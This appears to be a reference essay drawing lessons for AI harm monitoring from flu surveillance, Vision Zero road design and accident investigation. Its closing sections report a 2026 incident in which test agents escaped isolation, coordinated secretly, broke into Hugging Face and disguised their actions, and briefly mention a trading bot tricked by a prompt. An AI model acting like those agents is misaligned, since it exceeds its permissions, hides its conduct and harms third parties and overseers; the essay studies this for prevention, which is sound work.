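Forecasts work best for a variant that is already spreading. Predicting which new mutation will succeed is much harder. In 2021, Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues studied how influenza mutations had risen and fallen in the past. The best predictor of whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was, as one would expect from chance alone. Most other features they tested added little.

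Combining methods improves forecasts somewhat. John Huddleston and colleagues found in 2020 that the best forecasts of H3N2 a year ahead combined an estimate of harmful mutations with either antigenic tests or recent growth. VaxSeer, a more recent machine-learning system from MIT, predicts both which strains will dominate and how well a vaccine strain would match them. In a ten-year retrospective test, its H3N2 choices scored better than WHO's in nine seasons. This is promising, but the score measured laboratory match, which was a poor guide to protection in 2025–26, and nobody knows how many illnesses those choices would have prevented.

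WHO's advisers also prepare for abrupt changes. At each meeting, they review flu viruses that have jumped from animals to people and decide whether laboratories should develop candidate vaccine viruses against them in case one spreads widely.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Public health's sampling methods seem more useful for studying AI harm than the phases of an epidemic, which Abraham and colleagues used to describe it. Like pathogens, AI models change while people are measuring them, and incident databases miss most harm, so researchers need samples that don't depend on what journalists find interesting. Nowcasting, which corrects recent counts for reporting delays, could also help with the slow reports in the AI Incident Database, although a scandal that suddenly sped up reporting would distort the correction.

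Disease surveillance differs from tracking AI misuse in three important ways. The simplest is that attackers can read the published reports. WHO can publish exactly which mutations help a virus escape antibodies without helping the virus, but publishing ways around a chatbot's safeguards in the same detail would help attackers.

New AI models can also differ abruptly from old ones, and may be able to do something that no earlier model could. Viruses usually change more gradually. Subclade K is defined by seven changes from its parent in a surface protein of about 550 amino acids, and a vaccine based on an older relative still gave some protection. Omicron was an exception, arriving with more than 30 changes in its main surface protein and no close known ancestor. Jumps that large could be fairly common in new AI models, which would make forecasts from the previous version less reliable.

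The third difference is who holds the data. Laboratories upload flu sequences to a shared database. *Subclade K, the sequel*, from the Canadian Sentinel Practitioner Surveillance Network, describes how this let Canadian researchers use samples from around the world to flag worrying H3N2 mutations in October 2025. For a hosted AI model, the nearest equivalent is the company's private logs, although outsiders can send the model test questions, much as a laboratory tests a virus against serum.

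Flu laboratories can identify a new strain within weeks, but manufacturers then need half a year to produce a vaccine. A company can change a hosted AI model in days, so better surveillance could prevent more harm with hosted models than it can with flu.

### What an AI counterpart would record

Parts of such a system already exist. MITRE, a US research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws in 2025. Both depend on someone noticing a problem. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to group large numbers of conversations by topic without staff reading each one. A company can therefore study a broad sample while giving users some privacy, though it still chooses what to publish.

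The design below is this reference's own inference from influenza surveillance. Each record would need at least four fields:

| Field | Influenza equivalent | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, including its filters | Subclade | The April update, with the self-harm filter on |
| Technique | Mutations that help the virus escape | Instructions hidden in a web page |
| Setting | Patient's age, region and type of clinic | A coding agent with access to company email |
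| Outcome | Doctor's visit, hospital stay or death | Blocked by a filter, or money stolen |

An independent body would set the sampling rule and keep it the same across companies and versions. It would also record how many conversations it examined, so analysts could calculate rates.

Reviewers of a purely random sample would spend most of their effort on irrelevant conversations. If 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI reported, a sample of 10,000 users would include about 15. If the chatbot replied badly to 8 percent of them, the sample would contain about one bad reply. The Australian clinics avoid this problem by swabbing only people with a flu-like illness, a fifth of whom turned out to have flu. AI reviewers could similarly use an automatic filter to find relevant conversations, then sample from those at random. They would also need to check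 some that the filter rejected, to see what it misses.

The test-negative design could help even when companies keep usage figures secret. Suppose two versions of a chatbot are in use at the same time, and the new one accounts for 50 percent of billing complaints but 25 percent of complaints about dangerous medical advice. The odds ratio is (25/75)/(50/50), or 0.33, so the new version seems to produce about two thirds fewer dangerous answers for the same amount of use. The comparison fails if the new version's users ask fewer medical questions or are more likely to complain about their bills, so analysts would have to compare similar users.

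Sampling at AI companies would still miss open-weight models run on private computers. The closest equivalent to wastewater sampling might be collecting evidence of misuse elsewhere, such as a random sample of scam messages from email providers, whichever model wrote them. Investigators usually couldn't tell which model version was responsible, but they could see whether total misuse was growing and which techniques were replacing others.

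## Can safety be designed without waiting for crash data?

Road engineers can do some of their safety work without waiting for crash data, whereas health agencies can update a flu vaccine only after people have caught the new strain. Engineers using the Safe System approach limit crash forces to what a human body can survive, and work backwards from that limit to how fast cars can safely travel.

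Sweden's version is called Vision Zero, and its parliament adopted it by a large majority in October 1997. The long-term aim is a road system in which nobody dies or suffers a lasting serious injury. *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) explains the reasoning. People will always make mistakes, and their bodies can take only so much force, so the designers of roads, cars and rules must keep the force of every foreseeable crash below that limit. Road users still have to obey the rules, but if they break them and someone gets hurt, the designers have to take further steps.

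By this standard, a safe junction might have more crashes than a dangerous one, as long as none of them causes lasting harm.

### From energy to speed limits

A car of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². For a 1,500 kg car, that is about 52 kilojoules at 30 km/h and 145 at 50 km/h, so raising the speed by two thirds nearly triples the energy.

Higher speed also leaves less room to brake. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 km/h the car stops after 13.3 metres. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres before the driver touches the brake. If a child steps out 13.5 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the child at 50 km/h.

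The car's weight matters much less to a pedestrian. If the two move together after the impact, a 1,500 kg car pushes a 75 kg person to about 95 percent of its own speed, and a car twice as heavy pushes them to about 98 percent. Weight matters a great deal when vehicles collide. Two identical cars that meet head-on at 70 km/h both stop, as if each had hit a wall at that speed. If a car meets a 40-tonne lorry head-on and both are travelling at 70 km/h, the lorry throws the car backwards and changes its velocity by about 135 km/h.

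In a side impact, the occupant has only a door for protection instead of a long bonnet that can crumple. De Haven's formula for falls implies larger forces when the stopping distance is shorter, so the safe speed is lower. Tingvall and Haworth proposed these long-term maximum speeds:

| Crash that could happen | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Car hits pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h |
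| Cars meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| Car can only hit the road's own barriers and surroundings | 100 km/h or more |

A town that wants traffic to go faster than 30 km/h has to keep pedestrians away from it, and a country road needs a barrier between opposing lanes before its limit can exceed 70 km/h. These limits assume well-designed cars, drivers who obey the limit and occupants who all wear seat belts.

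They began as informed judgements. *Proposed speed limits for the 2030 motor vehicle*, by Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, notes that nobody had the data to validate them at the time, and that later attempts failed because speed records were incomplete and car models differed too much. The 70 km/h figure now looks optimistic. Rizzi and colleagues cite an American estimate that the risk of serious injury in a head-on crash is 10 percent at 53 km/h and 50 percent at 76 km/h. A smooth curve through those points puts the risk at about 36 percent when both cars are travelling at 70 km/h and neither driver brakes.

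Rizzi and six other experts then proposed speeds for a future in which every vehicle is a 2030 model or newer and brakes automatically. They suggested 40 km/h in towns where parked cars don't block the sensors' view, and 5 to 7 km/h in areas where pedestrians have priority. They set the acceptable impact speed for a pedestrian at zero, because the fall onto the road alone can cause a serious injury. For British roads today, the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) recommends 20 mph where cars mix with pedestrians or cyclists, and 10 mph in places such as streets around schools and hospitals.

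### Why the old risk curves were too high

The limit for pedestrians depends on how the risk of death rises with impact speed. NHTSA's *Literature Review on Vehicle Travel Speeds and Pedestrian Injuries* gave older estimates, in which 5 percent of pedestrians die when hit at 20 mph or less, 40 percent at 30 mph, 80 percent at 40 mph and nearly all at 50 mph or more.

Rosén, Stigson and Sander's *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk* found that every paper written before 2000 had used data heavily biased towards severe injuries. Investigators almost always record a crash that kills a pedestrian, but one that causes only a bruise may go unreported. A sample with too few survivors makes every impact look deadlier than it is. *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, which used German crashes from 1999 to 2007, found far lower risks and attributed most of the difference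 to this bias.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Severe cases were overrepresented compared with national estimates, so they gave the milder crashes more weight. They estimated a 10 percent risk of death at 50 km/h and a 50 percent risk at 68 km/h.

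If a study includes every death but only a share *s* of survivors, it overstates the risk of death, and a true risk *p* appears as *p*/(*p* + *s*(1 − *p*)). The last column below applies this formula to Monfort and Mueller's curve, with one survivor in six included. The values in the two right-hand columns are approximate.

| Impact speed | Older curve | Modern curve | Modern curve with five in six survivors missing |
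|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 40% | 8% | 34% |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 80% | 39% | 79% |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | nearly 100% | 82% | 97% |

The last column comes close to the older curve, so missing survivors alone could explain nearly all of the difference. This doesn't prove that the early studies missed exactly that share of survivors, and cars and medical care have changed too.

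Investigators also have to estimate the impact speed after the event. *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves* (Rosén and Sander, 2012) found that random errors in these estimates flatten the risk curve, so it overstates risk at low speeds and understates it at high speeds, although small errors did not change the curve much.

According to *Relative fatality risk curve*, the lower estimates caused confusion about speed policy. On the modern curve, the risk of death at 50 km/h is still roughly ten times the risk at 30 km/h, but a town might think it can keep a 50 km/h limit if nine in ten pedestrians survive an impact at that speed. Vision Zero also covers serious injuries, whose risk is 10 percent at 24 km/h, about 16 percent at 30 km/h, and 50 percent at 49 km/h. The body has no sharp limit below which everyone is safe, so someone has to decide how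 much risk to accept.

### How the designs performed

Sweden's best-known test of the approach was on country roads 13 metres wide. In the 1990s, these roads made up 3,500 km of the 100,000 km of national roads but accounted for a quarter of the deaths. Most victims died in head-on crashes or after leaving the road. From 1998, engineers converted many of these roads to a "2+1" layout, which has two lanes in one direction and one in the other, with the extra lane switching sides at intervals and usually a cable barrier between the two directions.

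Vadeby reports in *Results* that deaths fell by 77 percent, while the number of injury crashes hardly changed. Drivers hit the cable fairly often, but they no longer hit oncoming cars. Where the limit was 90 km/h, average speed rose by about 2 km/h, so drivers used a little of the extra safety to go faster.

The barrier seems to have made a large difference. iRAP's *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median* reproduces a 2009 evaluation that compared the rate of deaths and serious injuries on the new roads with the normal rate for similar roads. Where the limit was 90 km/h, the rate was 63 percent lower than normal on 2+1 roads with a barrier and 31 percent lower on those with only painted lines. The roads were not assigned to these designs at random, so other differences between them may have contributed.

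A later study, *Traffic safety effects of narrow 2+1 roads with median barrier in Sweden* (Vadeby, 2016), had a stronger design. It used a control group to allow for general trends and changes in traffic. It also corrected for regression to the mean, which matters because a road chosen just after a bad year will probably have fewer crashes the next year even if engineers change nothing. On converted roads 9 to 10 metres wide, injury crashes fell by 21 percent, and deaths and serious injuries by 50 percent, even though the speed limit on almost all of them rose from 90 to 100 km/h. The follow-up period was short, but the results agree with those from the wider roads.

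Löfqvist (2019) reports in *Road safety measures on Swedish roads* that motorcyclists' risk fell by 40 to 50 percent on 2+1 roads. Motorcyclists had worried that the cables on these roads would injure them.

Roundabouts work by slowing cars down and making them meet at shallow angles. In 2001, Richard Retting, Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues studied 24 American intersections that had switched from stop signs or traffic lights to roundabouts. After correcting for regression to the mean, they found that crashes of all kinds fell by 38 percent, those with injuries by 76 percent, and those with fatal or incapacitating injuries by about 90 percent. Cyclists may not share the benefit, since Stijn Daniels and colleagues found in 2008 that crashes injuring cyclists rose by 27 percent at 91 new roundabouts in Flanders.

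The effect of lower urban speed limits depends on whether drivers slow down. Using data from 1986 to 2006, Chris Grundy and colleagues found that casualties fell by 42 percent in London's 20 mph zones, which had speed humps and similar measures, after allowing for the citywide downward trend. In Belfast, the authorities lowered the limit on 76 streets using signs alone. Ruth Hunter and colleagues found that three years later average speed had dropped by only 0.8 mph, and the 15 percent fall in collisions could have been due to chance. New urban limits in Sweden lowered average speed by 2 to 3 km/h, from 43 km/h. If deaths in towns vary with about the third power of average speed, a common rule of thumb, this reduction would prevent roughly one death in six.

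### Sweden and France since then

In 1997, 541 people died on Swedish roads. In 2025, 203 did, the lowest number since the Second World War, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). The figures have systematically excluded suicides since 2010, but there were only 21 road suicides in 2024, so the exclusion explains little of the fall.

Sweden is still missing its targets. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) gives a maximum of 133 deaths for 2030. About 5,000 people were seriously injured in 2025, up about 5 percent in a year, according to Mörk (2026) in *GNS möte nr 2 2026*, the minutes of a meeting of Swedish road-safety bodies. Police figures, which measure severe injury differently, fell from 1,597 to 1,529 over the same period.

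Cyclists account for just over half of the 5,000, and about 80 percent of their crashes involve no other road user. Lower car speeds and median barriers do not help a cyclist who skids on gravel. Deaths of car occupants have fallen sharply, while cyclists' deaths have stayed about the same for 15 years. The approach has therefore worked best for the crashes its designers originally had in mind.

Vision Zero also didn't cause the whole fall in car deaths. At the same meeting, Anders Kullgren of the insurer Folksam said that better crash protection had cut the risk of death by 85 percent since the 1980s. People in countries without Vision Zero buy many of the same cars.

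France has had less success. Its commitment comes largely through the European Union, whose road safety framework for 2021 to 2030 follows the Safe System, according to the Council of the European Union. Provisional figures in ONISR's *2025 Road Safety Annual Report* (2026) put road deaths in mainland France at 3,260 in 2025, 2.1 percent more than in 2024 and about as many as in 2019. That is about 49 deaths per million inhabitants, compared with 20 in Sweden, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025*.

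In July 2018, France lowered the speed limit on most two-lane country roads without a barrier from 90 to 80 km/h, still above Tingvall and Haworth's 70. After protests, it let local authorities restore the old limit from the end of 2019, and many did. The EU as a whole is also making slow progress. Road deaths fell by 3 percent in 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*, but the goal of halving them by 2030 requires a fall of almost 7 percent a year over ten years.

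### Cost, zero deaths and weak implementation

One of Vision Zero's ethical rules is that society can never exchange life and health for other benefits. Critics reply that money spent on a quiet country road can't also pay for a hospital, where it might save more people. The 2+1 road does well on lives saved for the money because it mostly fits within the existing road's width. iRAP forecasts typical benefits of three to six times the cost. But it also forecasts that preventing one death or serious injury would cost $3,200 in India and $229,000 in Australia, where the benefits would only about equal the costs.

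Sweden makes such exchanges too. When it revised its rural speed limits in 2008 and 2009, it balanced safety against mobility, the environment and regional differences. The changes prevented about 17 deaths a year, mostly on roads where the limit fell from 90 to 80 km/h. On motorways where it rose from 110 to 120 km/h, about 15 more people a year were seriously injured. In practice, Vision Zero sets the goal, but competing goals still influence how fast Sweden moves toward it. This is reasonable, but it's a weaker principle than the one in the policy.

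Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) report in *Vision Zero* that the most common criticism is that zero is an irrational goal. People who can never reach a goal may stop trying. Tingvall and Haworth answer that zero describes the finished system rather than a target for a particular date, which helps planners choose what to build. They could add a barrier or a roundabout, for example, but not a wider road that encourages speeding. Officials can then be judged on interim targets. Sweden had 471 road deaths in 2007, far above its first interim target of at most 270, though nobody can know whether a more modest goal would have achieved more.

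Weak implementation seems to be the more serious problem. Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015 and aimed for no traffic deaths by 2025, but yearly deaths rose from under 200 to over 300 by 2023. A city audit blamed poor coordination and a lack of political support, among other things. Even in Sweden, according to Mörk's minutes, crash forces often exceed human tolerance because so many roads lack barriers and so many junctions are poorly designed. The policymakers knew this in 1997, so more crash data would not have fixed the roads and junctions.

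### What still depends on injury data

Designers who use tolerance limits are still learning from past harm. Every pedestrian risk curve is based on data about people hit by cars, and engineers set the limits for crash-test dummies from injuries to volunteers, cadavers and crash victims. Designers cannot set limits where such data are lacking. The European Commission says that too little is known to define tolerable speeds and road designs for motorcyclists, or for crashes between cars and lorries. Crash records are also the only way to confirm that a design works on real roads.

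Any one Swedish road has so few crashes that its recent record is a poor guide to its risk. iRAP instead rates roads by their features, such as barriers, junctions and roadside obstacles, so engineers don't have to wait for deaths on each road. It gave a 2.4 km stretch near Vanneberga in southern Sweden two stars out of five before its conversion to a 2+1 road, and three on average afterwards.

Human bodies also change much more slowly than vehicles, so De Haven's 1940s research on falls is still useful. Sport utility vehicles, for example, rose from 30 to 57 percent of registered passenger vehicles in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Monfort and Mueller estimate that at 56 km/h, a car of typical height has a 52 percent chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian it hits, while a typical pickup truck has a 91 percent chance. At 24 km/h, the figures are 9 and 11 percent. The strictest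 limits are therefore the least likely to become outdated when the product changes. A 24 km/h limit would protect people almost equally well from either vehicle, whereas the protection from a 56 km/h limit depends heavily on what people drive.

### Is there a tolerance limit for AI harm?

Capability thresholds are the closest thing AI developers have to a speed limit. A threshold is a level of ability at which a company commits to stronger safeguards, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. Google DeepMind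 uses similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

Companies have acted on such thresholds without waiting for an incident. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold its policy then set for help with weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. For a harm like an engineered epidemic, acting on a threshold is clearly better than waiting for enough cases to calculate a rate.

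Nobody has measured how harm varies with AI capability. Monfort and Mueller could plot injuries against speed, but an AI developer has test scores for capability and almost no data on harm. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left the effect of AI on beginners very uncertain, and success in it was still several steps away from harming anyone. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" help for a novice, and the company itself decides what counts as meaningful.

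Tingvall and Haworth's speeds also began as expert judgement, so the lack of validation doesn't make capability thresholds worthless. But the experts behind those speeds could draw on decades of injury research, and engineers could later check each design against crashes. Checking thresholds for the worst AI harms in the same way would require the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

Society's ability to withstand harm from AI also changes over time, unlike a skull's ability to withstand a blow. The same hacking ability does less damage after software companies fix their bugs, and more if attackers learn to combine it with other tools. A model can also become more capable after release when people give it better instructions or connect it to new software.

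A closer equivalent to a safe speed might be a limit on how much damage a single failure can do, though this is an inference from road safety, not an established method. If the trading bot that was tricked by a Morse code prompt had used a wallet limited to sending $1,000 a day, it would have lost at most $1,000 that day, whatever the trick, instead of the reported $200,000. The cap would work just as well with a different model, provided the model couldn't alter it. It is also easier to estimate how much money a household or business can afford to lose than how often the next model will be tricked.

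Other limits could work in a similar way. An agent that only needs to read a database shouldn't be able to delete it, and a bank can delay large transfers so that customers have time to cancel them. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences regardless of which model, if any, advised the customer. These barriers have gaps. A customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and 10,000 bots that each lose $1,000 lose $10 million in total.

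Limits of this kind are hardest to set for conversations. A chatbot can encourage self-harm without access to money or software, and people's responses to words vary far more than their responses to an impact at 30 km/h. Researchers could study which replies make a crisis worse, but much of the evidence would have to come from people who had already been harmed.

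## What can be learned from one incident or a near miss?

Designers who set limits in advance still need to know how harm happens, and they can sometimes learn this from a single case. If a lift falls because a bolt sheared, an engineer can examine the bolt, find the crack and check every other lift that uses the same part. The engineer can do this after one fall, but would need about 96 falls to estimate how often they happen to within 20 percent.

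Investigators can't tell from one broken bolt whether cracked bolts cause most falls or one in a thousand, so it is a poor guide to how much to spend on bolts. With only one case, they can also settle on the wrong explanation, so much of their work is testing explanations against physical evidence.

### A cargo door in the Pacific

On 24 February 1989, the forward cargo door of a United Airlines Boeing 747 tore open above 22,000 feet, soon after the plane left Honolulu. Part of the cabin went with it, and nine passengers died. The pilots turned back and landed with the other 346 people on board.

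The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents in the United States. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, and it can't make rules or fine anyone. Its investigators secure the wreckage and flight recorders, reconstruct the sequence of events, and ask at each step what should have prevented the accident. The airline and the manufacturer lend engineers because they know the design well, but the board keeps their lawyers out and writes the analysis itself. It then sends recommendations to whoever can act on them. The FAA can refuse, but it has to answer within 90 days. People suing for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, which keeps the investigation somewhat separate from the question of who pays.

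The board first investigated without the door, which was on the seabed. In April 1990 it concluded that the latches had not closed properly before take-off. That autumn the US Navy recovered the door from a depth of more than 14,000 feet, and its condition didn't fit that explanation. In 1992 the board issued a new report, which concluded that the door had closed properly, but a faulty switch or wiring had then started the latch motor and forced the latches open past locks that were too weak to hold them. Airlines replaced the weak locks with steel ones, which would probably have helped under either explanation.

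A near miss had already revealed the weakness in the cargo door locks. In March 1987, a Pan Am 747 could not hold cabin pressure after leaving London, and when it returned, ground staff found the cargo door partly open. The FAA ordered stronger locks in 1988 but gave airlines 18 to 24 months to fit them, and United had not yet modified the plane that left Honolulu. After nine people died on that flight, the FAA cut the deadline to 30 days.

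### How near misses enlarge a small sample

No US passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, so deaths in those 16 years could hardly show whether flying was getting safer. Near misses happen far more often. A runway incursion occurs when a plane, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* reports 33 incursions per million take-offs and landings in 2023, 30 in both 2024 and 2025, and 26 so far in 2026. With around 50 million take-offs and landings a year, a rate of 30 per million means about 1,500 incursions, enough to measure the rate to within about 5 percent.

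Analysts also have to count the right kind of near miss. The crash that ended the 16 years was a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people and had nothing to do with runway incursions. The NTSB then searched existing flight records and found 85 earlier occasions, in a little over three years, when a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically near the same airport. Anyone with access to them could have done this search before the collision.

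Road researchers count near misses by measuring time to collision, which is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. If a car doing 50 km/h is 20 metres behind one doing 20 km/h, the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.4 seconds. If the driver doesn't brake until the gap is 10 metres, the time to collision falls to 1.2 seconds. Researchers often treat anything below about 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict, and software can now detect such conflicts in video.

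Traffic conflicts predict crashes fairly well. A 1985 study of 46 intersections around Kansas City found that some types of conflict predicted average crash numbers nearly as accurately as past crash records did. In 1999 Tarek Sayed and Sany Zein found that conflicts accounted for 70 to 77 percent of the variation in crashes between intersections with traffic lights. Some of that agreement arises because busy intersections have more conflicts and more crashes.

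Suppose a junction has two crashes a year and 30 serious conflicts a day. It would take 48 years to record 96 crashes but just over three days to record 96 conflicts. Estimating crashes from conflicts, however, means multiplying the number of conflicts by the share that end in a crash, and that share must be estimated from other data. If the conflict count has a standard error of 10 percent and the share has one of 30 percent, the crash estimate has a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.30²), or about 32 percent. Filming the junction for longer would reduce only the 10 percent error. The share can also change with the product. A car that brakes automatically reacts faster than a person, so a gap of 1.2 seconds is less dangerous for it.

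### How close did a nuclear plant come?

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later, nearly the same sequence of events melted about half the core at Three Mile Island.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. For each event, its analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed, leading to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

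In this invented example, a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. Each probability applies only if the defences in the rows above have failed.

| Remaining defence | Both generators available | One generator under repair |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency generators fail | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Backup cooling pump fails | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Staff don't restore power in time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Core damage** | **0.00002** | **0.0003** |

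Each generator fails 3 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.09 percent of the time, but the table uses 0.2 percent because one fault, such as contaminated fuel, can stop both. Disaster was therefore 15 times more likely at the plant with a generator under repair, though the two events would look identical to the public because the control room lights stay on and nobody gets hurt in either case.

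The results are only as accurate as the model of the plant. In 1982 an early study for the programme estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years during the 1970s. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident. Even the lower estimate would have implied about seven. Plants improved a great deal after Three Mile Island, but the estimate was probably also too high, as industry analysts argued at the time.

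### Do small accidents have the same causes as large ones?

Heinrich, who pictured accidents as falling dominoes, also popularized the idea that small accidents are warnings of large ones. In 1931 he estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers took this ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, to mean that preventing small accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

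Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the original records are missing, as the safety consultant Fred Manuele has pointed out. Later statistics don't support the managers' reading. Between 2003 and 2023, the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses at private US employers fell by about half, while the rate of fatal injuries among all workers fell by only about an eighth. Most minor injuries are cuts and strains, whereas deaths usually involve vehicles, heights or heavy machinery, where there is far more energy to control. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery relied on injury rates to judge the safety of the whole process. Those rates were improving before an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005.

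The assumption is more reliable within one type of hazard. In 2004 Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared near misses, damage and injuries on British railways. Only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in how often they appeared, although the modest sample could have hidden other differences. Engineers can therefore learn a lot about cargo doors, but very little about engines, from a cargo door that opens slightly. For the same reason, thousands of rude chatbot replies would be poor evidence about whether an AI agent will break into another company's computers.

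### What the Hugging Face investigations found

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents still exchanged messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the breach to its test four days later.

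OpenAI's technical report covers events from May onwards, including the models' training. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They answered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they were given, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed.

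They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and some experimented with ways to disguise what they had done.

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this behavior. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. This is strong evidence from a single incident because the solvable tasks serve as a comparison group. But agents with more room to keep working were also more likely to join the board, so the comparison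 doesn't separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a long one.

The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The difference affects the choice of countermeasure, because keeping answers off the internet would help in the first case but do little in the second.

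Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same test, but they decided not to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of an internal service. It fixed the weakness that had allowed this and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't yet realize how significant the messages were, so the information hadn't reached the people in the company who could act on it.

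### What the outside investigators couldn't examine

| | NTSB after an air crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board decides | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Evidence | Legal power to demand it | Data that OpenAI supplied |
| Time | Usually one to two years | Six days on site |
| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Fixes | The board recommends them | Out of scope |

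The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how far the intrusion went. OpenAI examined the first question itself and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for working around obstacles, and that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This explanation is plausible and rather unflattering to OpenAI, but the outside investigators didn't check it. They also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

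Because there was so much data, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They are confident that they had most of the relevant messages, so the numbers of agents are probably about right, but their account of the agents' reasoning is less certain.

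Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for sharing so much, and they admit that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms, and asked for investigators to have access and editorial independence like the NTSB's. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts want a new federal agency to investigate such cases.

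METR has itself proposed fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months and would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the causes. The European Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and may eventually learn more through them. But it can fine the companies up to 3 percent of yearly sales, which may make them less frank.

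### The causes in a Haddon matrix

This matrix is the reference's own illustration, based mainly on OpenAI's account. Neither investigation sorted the causes this way.

| | AI agents | Test and computer systems | People and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Training had rewarded working around obstacles | Impossible tasks; a shared service connected agents that should have been separate | Warnings since May did not stop the tests for long |
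| During | Persisted for days and shared discoveries | Outside users had left login details exposed online | Monitoring of agents' reasoning focused on other work |
| After | Went on to attack OpenAI's own systems | Traces of earlier attacks helped another model regain access | OpenAI took a week to link the attack to its test |

The label "misaligned model" would fill only the left column, much as "alcohol" described only part of the crash on the rural bend. The middle and right columns list countermeasures that OpenAI could use with whatever model it tests next, such as removing impossible tasks or giving on-call staff a quick way to halt every test.

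### Which lessons outlast a model?

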